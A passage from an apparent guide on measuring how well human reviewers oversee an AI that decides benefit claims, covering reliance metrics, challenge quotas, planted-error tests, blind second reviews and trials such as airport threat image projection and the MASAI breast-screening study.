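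- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both were about 64% for the physicians who revised their diagnoses after seeing a language model's advice.

Suppose teams A and B both judge first and are right 90% of the time on their own. Each team again disagrees with the AI 1,320 times, and the AI is right in 960 of these cases and the team in 360. Suppose each team keeps its own answer on the 300 decisions it challenges and switches to the AI's answer on the other 1,020. The table adds two measures from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), switch fraction and accuracy after an initial disagreement.

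| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 1,020 of 1,320 (77%) | 1,020 of 1,320 (77%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 780 of 960 (81%) | 690 of 960 (72%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 120 of 360 (33%) | 30 of 360 (8%) |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 900 of 1,320 (68%) | 720 of 1,320 (55%) |

The switch fraction is as uninformative as the challenge rate, because it does not depend on who was right. In their review of 22 studies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism. They also criticise the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the AI's, because it counts cases in which the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone. High ratings of trust in the AI are no better evidence, since people can trust a system highly because it agrees with them.

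The two measures of appropriate reliance leave out the 40 claims on which the reviewer and the AI are both wrong at first. An office cannot calculate the measures if its reviewers see the AI's answer immediately. The measures have also had little testing on professionals. The participants were lay people in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

An office should report how often reviewers accept correct AI advice separately from how often they override wrong advice, because a combined score can rise when reviewers just agree more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations seem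 to have made people follow the advice more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

### Misplaced reliance or poor discrimination

A team can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's answer and the AI's and makes the best use of the available information.

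The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI, and it is 77% for both claims teams. The calculation also needs four results, given here as numbers of wrong decisions. It assumes that each of the 300 challenges ends in an override and that the ideal decision-maker can always tell whether the person or the AI is right.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the AI alone and the team alone | 400 | 400 |
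| Ideal decision-maker | 40 | 40 |
| Ideal decision-maker who may keep only 300 of the team's own answers | 100 | 100 |
| The team's actual decisions | 460 | 640 |

Combining the team's answers with the AI's could at best remove 360 errors. Reliance loss is the share of this possible gain that a team loses by relying on the AI too much or too little. It is (100 − 40) ÷ 360, or 0.17, for both teams. Discrimination loss comes from choosing the wrong claims on which to follow the AI. It is (460 − 100) ÷ 360, or 1.0, for team A and (640 − 100) ÷ 360, or 1.5, for team B. Helping either team see which answer is right would therefore reduce errors much more than telling it to trust the AI slightly more or less.

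This approach also avoids a contradiction in how people usually describe reliance. Team A does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that it should have followed the AI more, but it also accepts 280 wrong decisions, which suggests that it followed the AI too much. By Guo and colleagues' definition, both teams rely on the AI slightly too much, since the ideal decision-maker would follow it in 73% of disagreements.

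The main difficulty is deciding what the ideal decision-maker could know. Some files do not contain the deciding fact, so no reviewer can always tell who is right, and the figures above overstate the avoidable loss. At the other extreme, someone who knew only that the team and the AI disagreed would always follow the AI, and combining their answers would gain nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate upper and lower limits for the ideal performance.

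They also applied the method to a well-known experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The new analysis confirmed this over-reliance but showed that it reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging when to accept the AI's answer. Explanations that showed where the AI tends to fail might therefore have helped more.

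### Signals from the reviewer's work

Catch rates show how many errors get through, but not at which step reviewers miss them. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an AI's answer is wrong, checking it, and relying on it. They add that a person can check an answer without finding the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, and few measured the earlier steps.

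An office can reconstruct some of a reviewer's steps from its records. Suppose audits find 100 wrong refusals that reviewers accepted although the file contained contrary evidence. If reviewers opened the document containing that evidence in only 15 cases, the office should make it easier to find or require them to open it. If they opened it in 90 cases and entered the correct date from it in 80, then in those 80 they saw the evidence and still accepted the refusal. The office should then ask whether reviewers trust the AI too much or expect trouble if they disagree.

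Several other signals are useful, though none shows by itself that a review was good:

- **Time per case.** A fall in the median time for similar claims can be an early sign of fatigue. It can also mean that a new screen has made the evidence easier to find.
- **Evidence opened.** Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether people open sources and ask follow-up questions. Little checking combined with high reliance may be a warning sign even when agreement with the AI looks appropriate.
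- **Reasons given.** Chen and colleagues checked whether their AI reviewers named the actual fault when they rejected a wrong recommendation, and 98% of the time they did. An auditor could do the same for people. A reviewer who challenges a refusal over the handwriting, when the real fault is an overlooked letter, may have caught the error by luck.
- **Reversals on appeal.** Each reversal should lead the office to check whether the deciding evidence was already in the file. If the applicant supplied it later, the reviewer could not have used it. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about wrongful payments, since few people appeal against receiving money.
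- **Variation between reviewers.** If reviewers who receive similar claims have challenge rates of 1% and 9%, at least one of them probably has a poor threshold. The rates do not show which.

When an AI drafts text, reviewers may accept part of it and change the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring how much reviewers change, for example by comparing the draft with the final version. For a refusal letter, the office could count changes to the decision, the rule and the facts separately, because a reviewer who rewrites the greeting may not have checked the dates.

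### Decisions without a right answer

A catch rate has no meaning when both options are defensible, such as when a reviewer decides whether an illness excuses a late form. The office can still measure the AI's influence by randomising which option the AI argues for, as in Anthropic's trial with analysts. It can then compare how often reviewers choose an option when the AI argues for it and when the AI argues against it.

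If reviewers excuse the late form in 80% of cases when the AI recommends excusing it and in 45% when it recommends against, the AI's influence is 35 percentage points. On this scale, 0 means reviewers ignore the AI's advice and 100 means they always follow it. With 100 files in each group, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The analysts' figure for choices of method was 72 points.

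A high figure does not necessarily mean the decisions are bad, but it should worry an organisation that tells applicants a person made the decision. The office should run the test on closed or invented files, so that chance does not decide whether a real applicant receives money.

### When the challenge rate becomes a quota

A manager who worries about rubber-stamping may set a minimum number of challenges. Nobody seems to have tested such a quota on people who review AI decisions, but signal detection theory suggests that it would give reviewers a reason to lower their threshold for challenging and would not improve their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones.

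Suppose the office orders both teams to double their challenges from 300 to 600. The table shows the results if the teams either lowered their thresholds honestly or picked the extra 300 at random to satisfy the manager.

| | Extra errors caught | Extra challenges to correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Team A lowers its threshold | 56 | 244 |
| Team B lowers its threshold | 23 | 277 |
| Team A picks at random | 9 | 291 |
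| Team B picks at random | 11 | 289 |

If settling a challenge takes 20 minutes, the extra 300 challenges take 100 hours. An uncaught error wastes ten hours, so if reviewers honestly lowered their threshold for challenging, team A would save about 560 hours and team B about 230, before subtracting the 100 hours. Even team B would save time overall, as long as no more than 13 of its extra false challenges ended in wrong overrides. Random challenges would save only about as much time as they took to settle.

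The office may therefore be right to want more challenges, but a quota rewards random challenges as much as careful ones. Reviewers short of time at the end of the month will find it easiest to meet the quota by querying trivial details, such as a missing middle initial.

A fixed quota also goes out of date when the AI changes. If the AI's error rate fell from 4% to 2% and team A worked exactly as before, its challenges would fall from 300 to about 244, and the team would miss its target because the AI improved. If the error rate rose to 8%, the team should make about 412 challenges, but it would meet the quota of 300 well before the end of the month and might then relax. An upper limit is even more dangerous because it can stop reviewers from challenging errors they have already found.

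Once reviewers have a quota of challenges to meet, a sudden rise in the challenge rate also no longer reliably suggests that the AI has developed a fault. It may only mean that reviewers are trying to meet the quota before a deadline.

### Figures to report together

Review is meant to improve outcomes, and a high catch rate does not show how much it improves them. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". *Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Measuring harm prevented could reverse the ranking of the two teams. If team A's 120 catches were all small overpayments and team B's 30 were all wrongly refused sickness claims, and the office considered a wrongful refusal five times as harmful as a small overpayment, team B would have prevented more harm.

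The claims office could fit the most important figures on one page. It can leave out d′ and c, because anyone can calculate them from the catch rate and the false challenge rate.

| Figure | What managers might wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Challenge rate, beside the AI's error rate for the same period | That fewer challenges mean less careful reviewers, when the AI has improved |
| Catch rate, by type of error | That reviewers find forged receipts because they find missing signatures |
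| False challenge rate | That a team is skilled, when it challenges almost everything |
| Harm from wrong decisions after review, beside the harm if the AI had decided alone | That review helps, when wrong overrides cancel the benefit |
| Hours spent on reviews and on settling challenges | That a higher catch rate came free |

Each rate should appear with the number of cases behind it. If the office knows of only 20 errors in each team's cases, team A might have caught six and team B two. The 95% confidence intervals would run from 12% to 54% for team A and from 1% to 32% for team B. They overlap so much that the office could not be confident team A was better, even though its true catch rate in this example is four times as high.

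## Testing a workflow with planted errors, blind second reviews and trials

The claims office does not know which of this month's decisions are wrong, so it cannot tell from its records how many errors reviewers miss. It can measure how well the current review step works by putting known errors into the queue or having someone re-examine a random sample of finished claims. It needs a trial to find out whether a new screen or checklist would work better.

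### Planting an error, step by step

A planted error is a case containing an AI decision known to be wrong, which the office puts into the review queue to see whether the reviewer challenges it. The office might, for example, copy an old file in which the AI refused a sickness claim after overlooking the doctor's second letter, and change the names, dates and claim numbers.

Real past errors are better to plant than invented ones because they are mistakes this AI makes. A test built from errors that reviewers caught would overstate the catch rate, though, because those errors are easier to spot than average. Errors discovered on appeal would understate it, because a reviewer has already missed each of them. Random audits of the AI's decisions are the best source because they find both errors that reviewers caught and errors they missed.

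Planted errors should match real errors in type and difficulty. If a quarter of the errors found in audits are misread dates, a quarter of the planted errors should be too. To check difficulty, the office could give a few experienced colleagues both planted errors and real ones from recent audits, and time how long they take to find each. If they find the planted errors in two minutes and the real ones in six, the planted errors are too easy.

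Some of the copied files should contain no error. Otherwise a reviewer who learns to recognise copies can challenge them all and get a perfect score. Error-free copies also show how often reviewers challenge correct decisions.

A planted case must never take effect, so the software has to mark it where reviewers can't see and block the letter or payment that would normally follow. A reviewer may also phone the applicant, so the number has to lead to a colleague who knows about the test. Crime laboratories face a similar problem. In December 2015, Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that analysts in three of its nine disciplines no longer knew whether they were working on a real case or a test. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that blind testing requires case managers, who stand between the people requesting an analysis and the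 analysts doing it. Intake staff could play that part in a claims office. The Houston laboratory also planted cases with nothing to find. Of the 317 disguised blood-alcohol cases described in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*, 89 were negative.

Once the reviewer has decided, they should learn that the claim was a test and see where the error was. If they challenged the AI's decision, this has to happen before a senior colleague starts work on the challenge. The office then removes the test claim from its error statistics and from any data it uses to train the AI.

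### False weapons at the airport

For more than 20 years, airports have planted targets using threat image projection, which adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether it was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the projected image. A message also appears when a screener misses a projected item, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

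In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on false weapons predict how well they detect real ones. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of the items hidden in baggage. Screeners who scored higher on projected images also did better in these tests, and their odds of success rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in score. But scores were higher on projected images than in the covert tests, so a screener who spots 90% of false weapons will probably miss more than a tenth of real ones.

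Some projected images are easy to recognise as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. Of these images, 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a later experiment with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that items lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to detect. They estimated that without this flaw the share of projected items missed at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. That estimate leaves out the implausible scenes, which may help to explain why scores exceeded the covert results. In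 a claims office, an outdated form or an invented surname that reviewers have seen before could reveal that a case was planted.

Scores at the airport rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only a small share each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes cannot distinguish good screeners from poor ones. That advice suits an airport that wants to compare screeners, but an office that wants to estimate its catch rate should keep easy errors as common among its planted errors as they are among live ones.

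### Whether planting makes reviewers catch more

Airports also use projected images to counter the prevalence effect, hoping that screeners who often see fake weapons will search harder for real ones. The data from the European airport cannot show whether this works, because every screener saw projected images.

Laboratory evidence for planting errors is encouraging but narrow. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each added display. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the added displays contained the same letter, students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. In a further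 experiment, the added displays included both letters, one four times as often as the other, and overall detection rose from 68% to 76%. Becker and colleagues conclude that the added displays work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Planting misread dates might therefore help reviewers catch misread dates but not forged receipts.

More frequent targets can also make people object more often to harmless cases. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners examined bags for an hour, once with a threat in one bag out of eight and once with a threat in half of them. Both detections and false alarms were higher when threats were common. The screeners knew how common threats would be, but the shift developed over roughly the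 first 20 minutes, which suggests they had to encounter threats before they adjusted.

Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, perhaps because their letters were easy to tell apart. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies tested earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and those also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. There is therefore a stronger case for planting errors to measure reviewers than to improve detection.

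Making errors seem common in the claims office would also take many planted errors. Raising the share of wrong decisions in the queue from 4% to 10% would take about 670 a month. If each takes ten minutes to prepare and five to review, the work would take 167 hours a month, and reviewers would have to catch 17 more live errors to justify that time. Planting makes more sense for a rare and harmful error. If a forged receipt turns up once a month, planting ten more would make forged receipts eleven times as common.

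If planting errors changes what reviewers catch, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. When an office plants errors for a month and then stops, its reviewers may become less alert and catch a smaller share of errors than they did during the test.

Feedback on planted errors reminds reviewers that errors occur, so it probably avoids the problem that Caruso and colleagues found with feedback after every case, which mostly confirms that nothing was wrong. For live claims, a weekly summary may be safer than a verdict on each one, because summaries after a block of cases did not reliably change how much evidence people wanted. However, all the estimates came from a single publication.

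### Seven out of fifty

Suppose reviewers challenge 7 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 14%, but another 50 plants would probably give a different figure. With p for the observed share, n for the number of plants and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n).

For 7 of 50 planted errors caught, the interval for the catch rate runs from about 7% to 26%. At the office's error rate of 4%, and assuming an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes, a 5-minute review saves more time than it takes only if the catch rate is above 21%. The interval includes 21%, so the office can't yet tell whether its reviews save time overall. If it planted 200 errors and reviewers again caught 14%, the interval would narrow to between 10% and 19%, and the office could conclude that the reviews take more time than they save.

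The interval accounts only for chance. The planted errors may also be easier to catch than live errors, and planting more of them would not correct for that.

### What planting does to workload and trust

If planted errors made up 1% of the queue, the office would plant 100 a month and spend 25 hours preparing and reviewing them. Correct copies would take additional time.

Reviewers who discover secret tests may feel that their managers are trying to trap them. The office should tell reviewers that it plants errors and what it will do with the results, but not when the errors will appear. The airport's screeners knew that their employer tested them this way. Reviewers also need to learn which errors were planted to judge the AI fairly. If the office never told them, 100 planted errors a month would make an AI that is wrong 4% of the time look wrong 5% of the time.

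Planted errors can also give false reassurance. Buser and colleagues repeat a warning that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projected item. Similarly, a claims reviewer who challenges a refusal and learns that it isn't a test might drop the challenge, so challenges to real decisions should go to a colleague automatically.

The AI company TinyFish recommends tracking results for each reviewer, because a team average can hide one person's decline. But judging an individual takes far more planted errors than judging a team. At the airport, it took about 100 projected images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, and reaching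 that level took 214 images on average. A claims reviewer who meets ten planted errors a month would need almost two years to see that many. Until then, the office should use the results to judge the workflow and leave them out of appraisals.

### Blind second review of finished claims

Planted errors test whether reviewers catch the kinds of error the office already knows about. A blind second review can also find kinds that nobody has thought to plant. The office draws one random sample from the accepted claims and another from the challenged ones, mixes them, and gives them to a second reviewer who can't see the AI's answer, the first reviewer's decision or which sample a claim came from. The file should contain the original documents but nothing the AI wrote.

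Suppose the office samples 400 of its 9,420 accepted claims and the second reviewer finds that the AI was wrong on 13. Across all accepted claims, that is about 306 missed errors a month, with a 95% interval from 180 to 516. If the AI was also wrong on 17 of 100 sampled challenges, reviewers caught about 99 errors among their 580 challenges. The catch rate is then 99 ÷ (99 + 306), or 24%. The uncertainty in missed errors alone puts the rate between 16% and 35%.

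The scaling is essential because the office sampled 17% of the challenges but only 4% of the accepted claims, so missed errors are heavily underrepresented. Without scaling, the catch rate would appear too high, at 57%, because reviewers had challenged 17 of the 30 errors in the two samples.

### When the second reviewer is also fallible

Second reviewers make mistakes too. Let π be the true share of wrong decisions among the accepted claims, s the share of those that the second reviewer identifies, and f the share of correct decisions that the second reviewer calls wrong. The share the second reviewer reports as wrong is

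q = π × s + (1 − π) × f, so π = (q − f) ÷ (s − f).

In the claims office, 300 of the 9,420 accepted decisions (3.2%) are wrong. A second reviewer who catches 80% of these errors and mistakenly marks 2% of the correct decisions as wrong would report 4.5% of the accepted decisions as wrong. Without correcting for the reviewer's mistakes, the office would estimate 422 missed errors instead of 300.

Most of that excess comes from false reports, because there are so many correct decisions to misjudge. A third person can remove most of these false reports by checking the evidence for each reported error. If that leaves the equivalent of 240 confirmed errors and the second reviewer identifies 80% of errors, the true number is about 300. The office can check the 80% figure by putting known errors into the second reviewer's sample.

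The overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives another estimate of the total number of errors, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If the first reviewer finds n₁ errors in a set of claims, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the total is about n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Suppose that in 1,000 claims the first reviewer finds 10 errors and the second finds 24, with six found by both. The first reviewer caught a quarter of the errors the second found, so those 10 are probably a quarter of the total, which would be 40.

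This works only if the two reviewers' findings are independent. But both will tend to find easy errors, such as the missing signature, and miss hard ones, such as the forged receipt, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With an overlap of eight, the estimate would fall to 30 errors and the first reviewer's catch rate would appear to be 33% instead of 25%.

### Comparing two workflows in a trial

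An office that introduces a new screen and compares this month's results with last month's may credit the screen for gains that came from a better AI or easier claims. Random assignment avoids this. If only the screen changes, software can assign each claim to the old or new version at random. A new training course or pay rule affects everything a reviewer does, so the office has to assign reviewers at random instead. A checklist is harder to classify, because a reviewer who has learned from it to look for later letters will also look for them on claims without the checklist, which makes the checklist seem less useful than it is.

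Before the trial starts, the office should write down its main outcome and when the trial will stop. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and none has really changed, there is still a 40% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant.

The main outcome could be the catch rate on planted errors, with the same mix of plants in both arms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂, each arm needs about

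n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

plants. For a rise from 30% to 45%, that is 160 per arm. At 100 plants a month, the trial would take just over three months, which also gives the novelty of a new screen some time to fade. The office should check whether any gain in the first month is still there in the third.

The formula treats every planted error as independent, but if reviewers differ in skill, ten planted errors seen by one reviewer provide less information than ten seen by ten reviewers. When the office assigns reviewers to arms, it has to multiply the formula's number of planted errors by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of planted errors per reviewer and ρ measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. With 16 planted errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.05, each arm needs 280 planted errors and 18 reviewers.

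If the claims office has only ten reviewers, five in each arm, then at the same ρ even an unlimited number of planted errors would give no more information than 100 independent ones per arm (5 ÷ 0.05), so the trial could easily miss the improvement. The office would do better to assign claims rather than reviewers to the two versions, or to have every reviewer use both versions for several weeks each, in random order.

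Random assignment helps only with comparisons between the groups it created. Buser describes a four-month study in which an airport randomly assigned screeners to sessions of 20 minutes or up to an hour, using projected images to measure detection. In the long sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were examining many images a minute. But they could stop when they felt tired, and averaged 35 minutes. The data from later minutes therefore came disproportionately from screeners who still felt alert, so the study can't show how a compulsory hour would affect detection.

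Catching more errors may also take too much time. Lijo recommends auditing the finished work in both arms blind and reporting the remaining errors alongside the time spent. Suppose the new screen raises the catch rate from 30% to 45% and adds two minutes to each claim. Reviewers catch 60 more errors in 10,000 claims, or 0.006 per claim, so the screen saves time overall if an uncaught error wastes more than 2 ÷ 0.006, or 333 minutes. If reviewers also wrongly override 19 more correct decisions, and each wrong override wastes as much time as an uncaught error, the threshold rises to about 490 minutes.

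Measuring false challenges takes a much larger sample because the changes that matter are small. Detecting a rise in the false challenge rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 correct decisions per arm. Three months of live claims would supply enough, if someone determines whether each challenge was right.

### MASAI, a trial of a whole reading workflow

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women in a public breast-screening programme to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI arm, an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The AI also supported the radiologists' decisions, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast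 cancer screening*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports later results of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and a 44% lower reading workload for radiologists using AI.

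Finding more cancers does not prove that a workflow is better, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. These include cancers the readers missed. In the latest results, the AI arm had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that the AI arm was not worse than the standard arm by more than a set margin. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points, with a specificity of 98.5%.

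This is strong evidence that a workflow with much less human reading can do at least as well. It does not show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, because the arms differed in both how many people read each examination and what they saw. A claims office choosing between two whole workflows may not need to know this, but one that wants to know whether its reviewers contribute anything would still have to plant errors.

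A claims office also has no equivalent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. An illness that screening missed often causes symptoms later, but many applicants never appeal a wrong refusal, so the office may not learn of its mistake. It could look for such mistakes by contacting a random sample of refused applicants a few months later and asking for any evidence that was missing from the file.

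A trial's result may not hold for a later version of the AI. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions* retrospectively compared version 2.1 with the older version. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version, but it did not give the top score to more of the interval cancers. An update can therefore change which cases get a second reader, so an office should repeat at least its planted-error test after each major update.

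### When the review fails the test

The office should decide before the test what counts as failure. The claims office could count the test as a failure if the 95% interval for the catch rate lies entirely below 21%, the rate at which reviews start to save time. For decisions that can leave someone without income, the office should set a higher standard based on harm. The pattern of planted errors that reviewers missed can then help the office choose what to do.

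| What the test shows | First response to try |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch plants early in the day and miss them later | Reduce the volume |
| Reviewers never open the page with the error, or open it and still accept the decision | Change the design |
| An automated check finds plants that reviewers miss | Add the check and give people the exceptions |
| AI with review makes more harmful mistakes than people working alone | Stop using the AI for that decision |

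Reviewing fewer claims can make a review step worthwhile even if reviewers get no better at catching errors. At a catch rate of 14%, a 5-minute review saves 3.4 minutes on an average claim but 17 minutes on each of the 1,000 least certain claims, where one decision in five is wrong. The office can also narrow each review. Chohlas-Wood cites a US state where experienced staff took under 5 minutes to check only the income in a food-assistance case, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. The state projected that reviewing cases selected by three simple rules would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter. The office still has to randomly audit whatever people no longer check.

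A design change should address the step that failed. Putting the doctor's letter on the same screen, for example, won't help reviewers who already read it and still accept the refusal.

Before adding an automated check, the office should test it on the same planted errors. The check may do far better than people, as one did with the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, or it may miss the same errors as the first AI. The office should keep some planted errors out of the check's development, so that it can test the check on errors nobody tuned it to find.

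The office should stop using the AI for a type of decision when neither the AI nor the review is good enough. Suppose the AI is wrong on 12% of sickness refusals and reviewers correct 14% of those errors, which leaves 10.3% wrong. If staff working without the AI would get 8% wrong, the office should return these decisions to them, and it can keep using the AI for small payments. Where a wrong refusal could make someone lose their home, the office should return the decisions to staff while it works on a redesign, without waiting to see whether the redesign fails.

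After any change, the office should test again with new planted errors, because reviewers may recognise old ones that have been explained to them.
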